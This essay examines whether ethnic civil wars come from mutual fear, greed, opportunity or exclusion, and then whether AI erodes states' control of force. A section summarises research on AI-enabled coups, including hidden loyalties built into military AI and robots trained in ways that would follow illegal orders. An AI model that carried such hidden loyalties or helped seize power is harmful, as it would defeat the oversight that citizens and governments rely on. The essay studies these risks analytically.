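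But a leader can provoke more than one clash. If people treat each as new evidence, a second raises the estimate from 3 to about 8 percent, and a third to 21 percent. A government that controls the news might therefore eventually frighten even a trusting population. How long this takes depends on how frightened people were at the start and whether someone they trust tells them who really started the clashes.

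The defenders are probably right that existing fear makes manipulation easier, but they have not shown that manipulation is impossible without it. Their argument also risks being circular, because after a war it is easy to find a memory or an incident that made the fear plausible, and just as easy to overlook the same kind of memory in a country that stayed at peace.

### Gangs and looters

In *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000), the political scientist John Mueller questioned whether ethnic groups were fighting each other at all. He argued that small bands of criminals, football hooligans and other opportunists, encouraged by politicians, did most of the killing in Croatia and Bosnia. Most of the people they claimed to fight for were trying to hide, leave or avoid the draft. Serbia had great trouble filling its ranks in 1991 because so many reservists did not report for duty. One of the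 most notorious Serbian units recruited from the supporters of a Belgrade football club, and its leader, Zeljko Raznatovic, known as Arkan, had been a bank robber.

In *Ethnic Security Dilemma Regrets* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), Steve Saideman draws on Mueller to point out that in many of the classic cases, somebody had to bring in outsiders to start the violence. This is a problem for Posen's argument, because neighbours about to attack each other out of fear should not have needed help.

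Posen's account also includes small, fanatical bands, but he sees them as part of the way fear spreads, whereas for Mueller the war consists of their violence. The two accounts can describe different stages of the same conflict. For example, men who want cattle and cars burn a village, the survivors blame the men's whole group, and people who had no interest in fighting begin to buy rifles. Early on, a few hundred competent police might end the violence by arresting the gang, but that is no longer enough once both communities have armed against each other.

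Economists have also looked for greed by comparing countries. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that the risk of civil war was highest where exports of primary commodities, such as minerals and crops, were worth about 32 percent of GDP. They at first took such results as evidence of greed, since rebels can loot commodities, but later spoke of opportunity instead, because money also makes it possible to rebel for other reasons. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003) used a different list of wars and found no effect of commodity exports. The evidence that gangs did much of the killing in particular wars is therefore stronger than the evidence that greed explains where wars begin.

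### Where rebellion is easy

Fearon and Laitin themselves attribute civil war to opportunity. They studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and counted 127 civil wars. These wars killed at least 16.2 million people, five times as many as wars between states in the same period. Most were insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed bands fought from rural bases. There were often only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels, even where thousands of civilians died. A government that knew who the rebels were and where to find them could have destroyed them fairly easily.

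On this view, the deciding factor is whether a few rebels can survive. They do better in mountains, in large populations, and against police who are corrupt or badly informed. They don't need the support of most villagers, because they can credibly threaten informers if they know what goes on in the village. An army that doesn't know who the rebels are may punish whole villages, which produces more rebels.

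The table gives Fearon and Laitin's estimates of the chance that a civil war will begin within ten years in an otherwise typical country. Income is in 1985 dollars.

| Factor | Low value | Chance of war | High value | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $573 | 18% | $9,505 | 1% |
| Population | 1.4 million | 6.4% | 56.3 million | 16.4% |
| Mountainous land | none | 6.5% | about half the country | 13.2% |
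| Fuel provides a third of export revenue | no | 10% | yes | 21% |

Fearon and Laitin found no evidence that ethnic diversity affected the risk of civil war once they took income into account. Diverse countries did have more civil wars, but they were also poorer. The estimated effect of diversity was less than half its standard error. The result was about the same when they looked only at ethnic wars, which made up roughly half of the total outside the colonial empires. Countries with an ethnic majority and a substantial minority were not at greater risk either. Nor did democracy, income inequality or discrimination against minority languages and religions help predict where wars would begin.

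The theory of emerging anarchy predicts that diversity becomes dangerous where the state is weak. Diversity should therefore matter most in the poorest countries, whose states are usually the weakest. But in Fearon and Laitin's data, among the poorest countries, the more homogeneous ones tended to have more wars, which is a problem for the theory.

Two other results are easier to reconcile with the theory, and Posen would have expected both. The odds that a civil war would begin were 5.25 times as high in a country's first two years of independence as in other years, which for a typical country means an 11 percent chance of war in those two years. Fearon and Laitin expected this partly because of Fearon's earlier work on commitment. A new state has just lost the backing of the old imperial power, and nobody knows how well its army will fight. Political instability in the previous three years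 also raised the odds by 67 percent.

The income result is ambiguous too. Fearon and Laitin think that poor countries have more wars mainly because their police and armies are weak, although they acknowledge that this is hard to separate from the effects of bad roads and a lack of jobs for young men. But weak police also leave groups without protection from each other. Fearon and Laitin call their interpretation "more Hobbesian than economic", since both fears and opportunities help would-be rulers where the state is weak. Their figures are therefore strong evidence against ethnic diversity as a cause of war but provide very little evidence against fear as a cause.

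The data also leave out much of the violence that Posen's theory is about. A conflict counts only if the state, or someone claiming to be the state, is fighting an organised group. It must also kill at least 1,000 people, with at least 100 dead on each side. Two villages that destroyed each other while the government was absent would not appear, and neither would the violence in Tirgu Mures. Bleaney and Dimico (2009), in *Ethnic Diversity and Local Conflicts*, suggest that diversity leads to more frequent but smaller conflicts involving only some of a country's groups. If so, data on large wars would miss much of diversity's effect.

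### Exclusion from the state, and distrust inside it

Counting a country's ethnic groups does not show which of them controls the army. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) agree that highly diverse countries are not more prone to conflict, but find that the distribution of power matters. Armed rebellion is more likely in states that exclude much of the population from power because of its ethnicity. Violent infighting is more likely where many competing elites share power. Secessionist wars are more likely in states with little cohesion and a short history of direct rule.

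Fearon and Laitin found no effect on the outbreak of civil war from laws that discriminate against languages and religions, but a group can have its own schools and still have no one in the cabinet or the officer corps. In the province, the smaller community's position depends less on the language its children are taught in than on whether any of its members command the police.

This supports Saideman's version of the security dilemma, which centres on control of the government. It supports Posen's version less, since the excluded groups were rebelling against the state rather than attacking their neighbours. It also doesn't show that they rebelled out of fear, because people without a share of power have reason to be angry as well as afraid, and a correlation cannot separate the two motives.

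Exclusion also needs explaining, because a ruler who shuts out a large group makes an enemy of it. Philip Roessler, a political scientist who studies African governments, argued in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that rulers fear coups by their own partners in government, so they shut rival ethnic groups out and accept a higher risk of civil war.

Suppose a ruler shares power with commanders from another group and has a 30 percent chance of losing office to a coup. If he expels them, they have a 40 percent chance of rebelling, but they would win from the provinces only one time in four. Expelling them cuts his chance of losing office to 10 percent, so he does it, even though it makes a civil war much more likely. The commanders can work this out too, and may attempt a coup before he acts.

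This is very close to a security dilemma, but between partners in a government rather than neighbouring villages. Each side has armed men near the palace, an attack would come without warning, and neither side can credibly promise not to attack. Striking first matters more here than it does for most village militias. The state has not collapsed in this case, but the conflict over who controls it may bring it down.

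### Foreign patrons

Groups may also fight because a foreign government will pay them to. Suppose two communities dispute a revenue of 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Without outside help, some peaceful division is better for both than fighting. If a foreign government offers one of them support worth 25, but only if it rebels, the two sides together can expect 105 from a war and only 100 from peace. No peaceful division can then give both sides as much as they expect from war, even if each knows everything about the other and keeps every promise it makes.

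Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth (2017) develop a fuller model of this kind in *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War*. They argue that researchers have neglected foreign support as a cause of civil wars because most look only at domestic conditions. Before Angola's civil war, for example, rival movements presented themselves to appeal to the United States or the Soviet Union, and each expected enough outside help to win.

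Several studies have found that civil war is more likely in ethnically polarised countries, which have a few large groups instead of many small ones. Sambanis and colleagues find that this was true only during the Cold War, when groups had more reason to expect a foreign patron. They also find that minor conflicts were more likely to grow into civil wars when other countries sent troops. They call the Cold War result consistent with their theory but not conclusive. The Cold War differed from later decades in many ways, and a foreign government may send troops because it already expects a conflict to grow.

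The wars after the Soviet collapse include a well-documented case of outsiders arming a group. In 1992, Russian-speaking separatists fought Moldova's government in the region along the Dniester river. The chief of the Russian 14th Army's garrison in Tiraspol, the separatists' capital, confirmed to Kaufman in an interview that their weapons had come from that army. According to a former Moldovan security adviser, the army's commander sold them for personal profit. The separatists may well have feared Moldova's new government, but fear doesn't explain how they were able to fight it.

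A patron seems to matter more to larger minorities. *Ethno-nationalist Triads* (2009) finds that, in Eurasia and North Africa, having ethnic relatives abroad raises the risk of conflict more when the excluded minority is relatively large. A very small group may doubt that it could win even with help.

Foreign support for a government can also prevent rebellion. Before 1990, France was ready to defend the rulers of many of its former African colonies. Fearon and Laitin count 3 civil wars that began in that period in 16 former French colonies south of the Sahara, compared with 17 in the region's 25 other countries. After they control for other conditions, the difference is smaller and could be due to chance.

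### Albania, Baghdad and Mogadishu

Statistics on countries with weak states provide little evidence about what happens when a state's control disappears altogether. Albania, Iraq and Somalia each went through this, with very different results.

Albania in 1997 came about as close as any country has to the story of the unguarded depot. That winter, fraudulent investment schemes that had taken the savings of much of the population failed. Protests grew into an uprising, and in March the government lost control of the south. Soldiers and police left their posts, and crowds all over the country emptied the army's depots. By common estimates, they took more than half a million weapons. Most men knew how to use them because they had done military service.

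Albania also had divisions along which it might have split. President Sali Berisha came from the north, the uprising was strongest in the south, and the two regions speak different dialects. The country had Muslim, Orthodox and Catholic communities. Gangs took over some towns, and perhaps 2,000 people died over the year, many in robberies, feuds and accidents. But neither the regions nor the religious communities fought each other. An Italian-led international force arrived in April, and Berisha's party lost an election in June.

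Defenders of Posen's theory can point out that some of his conditions were missing. Albania's regions and religions had no recent history of massacring each other, and people were angrier at the government and the swindlers than at their neighbours. This is a reasonable answer, but it means accepting that weapons, military training and the absence of police were not enough to start a war between groups, even where a regional rivalry existed. Many people evidently armed themselves against criminals, or because everyone else was doing so, without deciding that another community was the enemy.

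In Baghdad, the collapse did lead to sectarian war, but not immediately. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003, and the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army the following month. Looters emptied government buildings and arms dumps. Sunni and Shia Arabs lived side by side in much of the city, and neighbourhood militias formed to protect them. The killing was far worse in 2006, after bombers destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra, than in the first months after the collapse. It should have been worst in those first months if groups that are exposed and intermixed attack as soon as they lose the state's protection.

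Meanwhile, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq had been bombing Shia civilians to start a sectarian war. This resembles Baliga and Sjöström's extremist, who provokes one side to bring the other into the fight. As the state returned, Shia militiamen joined the new police in large numbers, and many Sunnis came to fear the police as much as the militias. By then, a government controlled by their rivals endangered them as much as the lack of a government.

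Saideman describes a study of why violence in Iraq fell during the surge, the American troop increase of 2007. One explanation was that militias had finished separating Sunnis and Shiites, so neither group had reason to fear the other. The study found that violence was not related to how mixed an area was. As neighbourhoods became homogeneous, the violence moved elsewhere, and militias used these neighbourhoods as bases for further attacks. The study attributed the fall in violence to the surge combined with a revolt by Sunnis against the extremists in their own group.

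This is direct evidence against the idea that separating groups removes their reason to fight. Saideman welcomed it as support for his own view, so he is not neutral. The finding also concerns where violence occurred and why it declined, so it does not rule out that the residents who first joined the militias were afraid, and many of them had good reason to be.

Orchard (2004), in *The State as Villain*, argues that Siad Barre's regime, not hatred between clans, brought down the Somali state. He uses Brian Job's idea of an "insecurity dilemma", in which a weak regime's main concern is its own survival and the main threats are internal. Such a regime has reason to spend scarce money on soldiers and to treat any movement with a rival identity as dangerous, which creates the enemies it feared.

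Barre took power in a coup in 1969. After Somalia lost a war with Ethiopia in 1978, some of his officers tried to overthrow him. He came to rely on a few related clans and punished others collectively. In 1988 his forces bombed Hargeisa, the main city of the Isaaq clan, where rebels had a large following. Armed movements from several clans were fighting him by the time he fled Mogadishu in January 1991. None could replace him, and later that year two factions of the movement that had taken the capital were fighting over it.

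Mutual fear may help to explain this second war, which Fearon and Laitin count separately from the first, but the faction leaders also had a presidency, a port and relief supplies to fight over. Fear of neighbours cannot explain the first war, because clans were arming against a government that was attacking them. Orchard argues more generally that Posen's theory begins when the state has already weakened and treats the state as absent. It doesn't explain why states collapse, which is often in large part because of the people who ran them.

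Somalia also shows why measures of ethnic diversity can mislead. Nearly all Somalis share a language and a religion, so the country scores as very homogeneous, but the fighting was between clans. People came to fear other clans and look to their own for protection because the regime had rewarded and punished them by clan.

### Can statistics detect fear?

Few statistical studies have tested the security dilemma itself. One difficulty is that national figures don't show who lives next to whom. Suppose two countries each have equal numbers of two groups. In the first, the groups live in separate provinces, and in the second, every district is evenly mixed. The standard index of diversity, which is the chance that two randomly chosen citizens belong to different groups, is 50 percent in both countries. Within a district, that chance is zero in the first country and 50 percent in the second.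 Posen's argument about exposed settlements applies mainly to the second country, which the national index cannot distinguish from the first.

Melander (2009), in *The Geography of Fear*, addresses this by examining regional ethnic diversity. Tang observes that Melander's work on the dilemma is essentially about the need to preempt, so it concerns the narrow sense of the term. Regional diversity suits this purpose better than national diversity, but it still measures where groups live rather than how afraid they are. Mixed districts also make it easier for gangs to find victims and for extremists to stage provocations. To separate the effect of fear from these other effects, a researcher would need to know what people believed about their neighbours before the fighting, and when they began to arm.

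*Disarming fears of diversity* tests whether governments of diverse countries build up their armed forces to prevent internal conflict. It finds that more diverse countries had lower levels of militarisation from 1988 to 2002. This suggests that governments do not see diversity as a threat that requires soldiers, but it does not show how frightened communities would act once government forces had left.

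Bormann and Hammond (2016), in *A Slippery Slope*, provide better evidence that violence creates new fears. They studied ethnically divided countries that had already had an armed conflict, using maps of group settlements and conflict zones from 1946 to 2006. New ethnic civil wars were most likely to begin close to existing ones. The risk also rose when a government was fighting more rebel groups or had been fighting for longer.

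One rebellion may lead to others for two kinds of reason. An army that can't identify rebels hurts bystanders from other groups, who may then listen to radicals they had previously ignored. The government also has fewer troops to spare, and its failure to win shows other groups that rebellion might succeed. Almost 60 percent of civil wars break out while the same government is already fighting another group, and in about half of those cases the new rebels have no history of conflict.

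The first reason involves fear and resentment, and the second involves opportunity. The statistics suggest that both matter, but they concern wars against governments. They are therefore evidence that fear can spread a war to groups previously at peace, but only indirect evidence that groups attack each other preemptively.

### Which parts of the theory survive

The claim with the least historical support is that the loss of central authority is enough by itself to make neighbouring groups fight. Albania and the delay in Baghdad both contradict it. Posen did not put it quite so strongly, since he also considered history, settlement patterns and the balance of power, but the phrase "emerging anarchy" encourages that reading.

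The claim that wars start between two sides that both want only safety has very little support either. Tirgu Mures is a plausible example of violence between two such sides, but it was a riot, not a war. In Croatia, Iraq and Somalia, some of the people who most influenced events wanted territory, power or a sectarian war.

A narrower claim about what happens after violence has started fits the evidence better. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, whom Bilgic quotes, argued that "regardless of the origins of ethnic strife", communities must mobilise for their own defence once they can no longer rely on the state. This is compatible with what Gagnon and Mueller say about who starts wars, and with Bormann and Hammond's finding that wars spread to nearby groups. On this view, fear is one reason why a few violent people can draw in many peaceful ones.

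The argument about commitment holds up better than the one about misperception. Fearon's theory predicts the high risk of war in new states, and Roessler's account of coups and exclusion depends on the same inability to make lasting promises. Neither requires the two sides to be innocent or mistaken, since a frightened minority may be right about what the government will do to it in five years.

The theory should also give more weight to the state as a source of danger. The evidence on exclusion, the police in Baghdad and the conduct of Siad Barre all suggest that groups have often had more to fear from a hostile government than from their neighbours when there was no government. Restoring a state's power will reassure a frightened group only if the group has some protection against the people who run the state.

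## Does AI weaken the state's control of force?

A state can gain power and still lose control if armed groups gain power faster. Suppose the province with the two communities has 1,000 police officers, and its armed gangs have 100 members in total. Ten years later it has 2,000 officers with better cameras and radios, but cheap weapons have helped the gangs grow to 500 members. The police now outnumber the gangs by four to one instead of ten to one, and they can no longer stop every raid.

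The state's control of force erodes when its strength falls relative to that of the people it must restrain. Measures of state capacity are not enough to detect this, because they cover only the state's side. In *Statehood Without Capacity*, Spruk (2026) includes legal capacity along with coercive, fiscal and administrative capacity, and assumes that improving one is worth more when the others are strong. For example, cameras that identify a gunman achieve little if no court will try him. Spruk, who does not discuss AI, also argues that a state's diplomatic recognition can grow while its capacity stays weak. A government may therefore keep its embassies and its seat at the United Nations after losing control of its provinces.

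When a state loses control of force, that control may spread to many small groups, such as militias, gangs and rebels. It may pass to a few companies that sell protection or own the most capable AI systems. Or a faction inside the state, such as a president's inner circle or a group of officers, may capture the army and police. This also weakens the state's control of force, even if the army grows stronger, because a state must restrain its own officials.

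Spread sets groups against each other most directly. It recreates the situation Posen described, in which neighbouring communities can hurt each other and nobody can stop them. Capture sets everyone outside the faction against the government. Where politics follows ethnic lines, this may set one group against another, as in Saideman's version of the security dilemma, in which groups fear whoever commands the army. Company control divides groups only if some can get protection and others can't. If only one community in the province can afford a private security network, the poorer community will live beside cameras and drones run on its neighbours' behalf.

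### Why force might spread

The fear that technology will put force beyond the state's control is older than today's AI systems. An essay by Phil Torres in Nautilus used political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for a world where a few people can kill very many. Torres argued that if anyone could attack anyone else from anywhere, states could no longer referee between their citizens, which was Hobbes's reason for having states. Torres conceded that defensive technology might outpace offensive technology, and the argument depends heavily on which is ahead.

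In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond makes the broader argument that AI puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between a state that restores order through mass surveillance and institutions that fail to adapt and break up. Hammond's reason is that AI reveals things that used to be hidden, for instance by identifying people from the way they walk. Hammond compares it to cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothing. If such glasses suddenly went on sale, people could get used to living without privacy, line their walls with lead, or ask the state to ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. They could not rely on everyone to go without, because each person would gain from a pair whatever the others did.

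In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond gives two reasons why governments might weaken. Constitutions restrict governments' use of AI more than private organisations' use, and the private sector adopts AI faster. For example, if AI could detect lies from video, the right against self-incrimination would limit its use against suspects in the United States. But an employer could secretly record a worker's face and run the test, and the law against lie detectors at work would be hard to enforce. Hammond expects "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

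This argument applies better to regulation than to force, since being able to read its employees' faces does not give a company armed power. The same essay also contains evidence for the opposite view. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the spread of railways and telegraph lines across the United States between 1817 and 1905. As these made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, the federal bureaucracy grew. AI also makes monitoring easier. Hammond's main historical comparison supports both views too, since in this account the printing press helped to cause civil wars and uprisings but ultimately consolidated the modern nation-state.

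Hammond later developed the argument with two co-authors in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes society and an "absent Leviathan" too weak to keep order or protect people's rights.

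Bullock and colleagues argue that much depends on who adopts AGI first. If it spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments, it could erode the state's authority and help malicious groups coordinate insurgencies. If governments use it effectively without new restraints, they could watch and control their citizens more closely than ever before. Governments and private actors would also compete over how much the state can see, in what Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments, for example, made economic activity easier to trace, while cryptocurrencies created new ways to launder money. AI could help officials find patterns in large amounts of data, but it could also help people invent identities and complicate their finances.

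They show that spread is possible and state the condition it depends on, but they do not establish that armed groups will adopt AI faster than governments. A software company can move faster than a ministry, but a militia may not, because, like a ministry, it has to find people who can make the technology work, often while hiding from the army.

### Why states might become harder to resist

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this restrains them in two ways. A government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits its soldiers and police from, because they might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop unrest before it grew large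 enough to matter.

The need for tax revenue also restrains governments. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to give their citizens less say. Kulveit and colleagues think the same could happen in a state funded mainly by the profits of AI systems. They expect elections to continue, perhaps alongside lower crime and better services, while citizens lose their influence and even politicians come to rely on systems they don't understand.

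If they are right, AI will strengthen the state against nearly everyone it has to restrain. That would make militias less dangerous but would not necessarily make minorities feel safe. A mixed police force, one of Lake and Rothchild's safeguards, reassures a minority partly because officers from the minority would hear of a planned attack on their group and might refuse to take part. A force of machines would have no such officers, so the minority would have to trust whoever commanded it.

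*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, is about whether anybody deserves that trust. Someone planning a coup today needs officers who will join and soldiers who will follow them. Forethought describes several ways AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. An AI developer's chief executive could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a seizure of power, design weapons or take over military systems. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters.

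One of its scenarios begins without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival country, an army hurries to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly decides what they should do if the two conflict. In some situations, the robots would therefore follow an illegal order. A coup might need only some of the country's forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

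Both arguments are about the future. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its case on incentives and historical comparisons, and Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks it described depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time, and better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but governments still rely on human soldiers and police to hold territory. The arguments are strongest as warnings about what rulers could do once they no longer needed those soldiers and police.

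Preventing capture could also conflict with preventing spread. Forethought recommends that AI companies share their capabilities with several independent bodies, that armies buy AI systems from more than one provider, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Its proposals address stable democracies, where these precautions are sensible. But in a country that might break up along ethnic lines, AI forces under separate commanders could become separate armies. In 1990, Yugoslavia's federal army impounded the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces because it saw them as a threat, even though they were part of the same military system.

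### Protection for sale

In the third essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond imagines what happens if the American government hardly changes while AI improves. Governments that adapt slowly break up or shrink to a few core tasks, and private organisations take over much of the rest, including security. Airports already work somewhat like this, since travellers accept searches and face scanners there that they would not accept in the street. In Hammond's scenario, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and facial recognition, and businesses settle disputes through private AI arbitrators. By the 2040s, many cities have become company towns with guarded entrances, and militias and drug cartels threaten the people who live outside.

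In this scenario, companies control some of the armed force, and the rest has spread to militias. People with money live in walled areas that the companies protect, while everyone else faces the militias. If wealth is divided along ethnic or religious lines, protection will be too.

*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, spring 2026) suggests that where a state no longer keeps order, companies with data centres and drone factories, or warlords with AI-equipped drones, might play a role similar to that of the Hudson's Bay Company. The British Empire gave the company authority over vast territories in North America, where it raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated independently with Indigenous peoples.

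A state can allow private security and still control force, since Weber's definition includes force that the state permits. The state starts to lose control when it can no longer withdraw that permission. A useful test is therefore whether governments can still make powerful companies obey.

The United States passed this test in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI, another leading developer, limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government early access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October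 2026) nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The American government made the company take its best products off the market for nearly three weeks, so the company is not a sovereign power. The episode also contradicts Hammond's assumption that the government would respond slowly or hardly at all. But few other governments could have done the same, because most leading AI companies are outside their jurisdiction. If a small country's police relied on a foreign model, an order from the developer's government could cut them off without warning. The episode is also relevant to capture, because a government that can order a model off the market may be able to reserve it for a few officials, which is one of the dangers Forethought describes.

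### What armed groups have done with drones

Drones provide some of the clearest evidence that armed groups can now do things that once required an air force. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels. The cartels carried out 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. At that pace, the total for 2023 would have been about 520, roughly a hundred times as many as in 2020.

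AI cannot explain most of this growth. The number had already passed 200 a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the cartels mainly needed cheap commercial drones and people willing to adapt them. The count stops in mid-2023, so it cannot show whether more recent AI has made a difference.

Later events suggest that the danger has grown, but they don't show how much AI contributed either. In May 2025, drones hit the airport and fuel depots of Port Sudan, the seat of Sudan's army-led government, far from the front line. The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting in the civil war. In August 2025, Colombian officials blamed a rebel drone for the loss of a police helicopter in which at least twelve officers died. At least six foreign states provide material support in Sudan's war, according to Kempkey and colleagues, so an armed group's ability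 to strike distant targets there may partly reflect another government's strength.

States have made the clearest military uses of AI. By September 2024, a Ukrainian system that searches drone footage was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. In 2025, Ukrainian units used drones that coordinated a strike among themselves after an operator had chosen the target. Kempkey and colleagues report that no one had yet been seen using swarms that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

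The essay in The New Atlantis argues that cheap AI drones will weaken fragile states' control of their territory, while stronger states adapt by tightening surveillance and borders. Its two main examples are from June 2025, when Ukraine struck bombers deep inside Russia and Israel disabled Iranian air defences with drones launched from inside Iran. Both attacks show that a country's size protects its bases less than it once did, but governments with capable intelligence services carried them out. A rebel group can buy similar drones, but it would find it harder to learn what to attack and when.

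Kempkey and colleagues conclude that armed groups have so far acquired human skill from others, but not knowledge of AI. Ukraine has investigated reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined its foreign legion to learn drone warfare. It also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that overthrew the government in December 2024. The group had been making its own drones since 2019, and Ukraine's help played only a modest part, according to the same reports.

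Skill of this kind spreads slowly because people have to learn it from each other and practise. AI's distinctive effect would be to let an untrained group do what only an experienced one can do now. Cheap hardware has already lowered the price of an attack, but this effect of AI is still mostly a forecast.

It is also uncertain whether drones favour attackers. In Ukraine, they have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured assaults. If the same happened in a civil war, the army would find it harder to retake a rebel province, which would weaken the state's control. But rival communities could also defend their own villages better, so they might have less to fear from each other's ground attacks. Drones could therefore weaken the state without giving every group a reason to strike first.

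### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI's contribution is easier to see in cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models.

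Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That was more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the total does not show how many. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, December 2026).

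The British agency found that the attacks were new only in being faster, cheaper and more persistent, and it thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This counts against the idea that AI has given small groups a weapon that states cannot stop.

But a greater number of ordinary attacks can still do a lot of damage. If good practice stops 95 percent of attacks and a country goes from facing 1,000 a year to facing 8,000, the number that succeed rises from 50 to 400. Good practice also requires capacity, which the places that need it most may lack. A British hospital can hire people to update its software, while a provincial police station in a poor country may be using old computers that nobody maintains.

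Most cyberattacks steal data or money, so they matter less for control of force than one might infer from these numbers. They cannot occupy a village or drive out its inhabitants. They weaken the state's control directly when they disable systems that police and soldiers depend on, or cut off power and water for long enough that people look elsewhere for protection. Victims may also struggle to find out who was responsible.

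The attackers' methods show the limits of the American government's June order to Anthropic. Such an order can remove a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even a government with great power over AI companies can have little power over many of the people who use AI. The order did show that governments can act against the most capable models while their developers control access to them.

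### Small wars and fragile states

In a related 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues ask how much wars other than great-power wars, including civil and proxy wars, add to the risk of a catastrophe as AI improves. They test three hypotheses: that such wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI.

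They first draw up a causal model for each hypothesis. For the first two, they then break the risk into factors that multiply together and use published research and historical cases to judge which way each factor will move. The expected harm from terrorism, for example, is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per successful attack. They express their judgements using the British government's yardstick for intelligence assessments, in which "likely or probable" means a chance of 55 to 75 percent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50 percent.

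They conclude that more small wars would probably increase the chance of great-power war, and they rate an increase in the expected harm from terrorism as "likely or probable". They consider the third hypothesis plausible but too speculative to quantify. They find little evidence for the common assumption that small wars matter much less than great-power conflict, at least for the first two hypotheses. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war from all causes, so they can't compare the two.

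These verdicts concern the direction of change, not its size. If AI raised the number of terrorist attempts by 20 percent and their chance of success by 50 percent, expected harm would rise by 80 percent. If it raised each by 1 percent, expected harm would rise by about 2 percent. Both results would fit the paper's conclusion.

The paper also assumes that armed groups and smaller states will get AI capable enough to matter, which is part of what the argument for spread would need to prove. All its assessments depend on this assumption, but the paper does not forecast when or whether this will happen. It is mostly about what small wars lead to, while the worry about erosion is that AI will cause more of them. There were 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in any year since records began in 1946, but the total does not show that AI was responsible.

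The evidence on terrorism suggests that AI has changed little so far. Kempkey and colleagues cite several attacks and plots from 2025 in which people used AI for planning, but they found little evidence that it improved the results. In the European Union in 2024, attackers still used arson, bombs, knives and guns, and extremists mainly used generative AI for propaganda. Terrorism is heavily concentrated where states are weak, though. About nine in ten attacks and 98 percent of deaths happen in countries already in conflict, and studies have found that armed groups survive longer in weak states.

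AI is therefore most likely to erode control of force where the state already had little of it. A strong state can add AI to working courts, tax offices and police forces, while a weak one may face the same drones and cyberattacks without these advantages. Kempkey and colleagues worry that a government worn down by a long war might hand intelligence and administrative work to AI systems it no longer has enough officials to supervise.

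They also raise the opposite possibility, that AI could strengthen fragile institutions by improving records and coordination and reducing corruption. They call this "even more speculative" than their main argument, because it depends on each country's conditions and on whether AI helps officials or replaces them. But better records could add to a state's force. In 2014, soon after its army lost the city of Mosul to the Islamic State, the Iraqi government discovered that it was paying 50,000 soldiers who did not exist or did not turn up for duty.

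A state may fail to act on the problems that AI finds. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used an AI model to look for fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that some of the companies it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results and often responded late or inconsistently. Similarly, an AI system that found missing soldiers would strengthen an army only if somebody was willing to dismiss the officers who had been collecting their pay.

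## Does AI weaken shared knowledge and verification?

Suppose a barn burns down on the boundary between the two communities, and a video appears that seems to show armed men setting it alight. To respond sensibly, each side's leaders need to know whether the video shows something that really happened and, if so, who the men were. If the neighbouring leader sends a message denying responsibility, they need to know whether it came from him. If he promises to keep his men away from the boundary, they need to know whether he is doing so. These questions concern events, attribution, authenticity and promises, and AI affects each differently.

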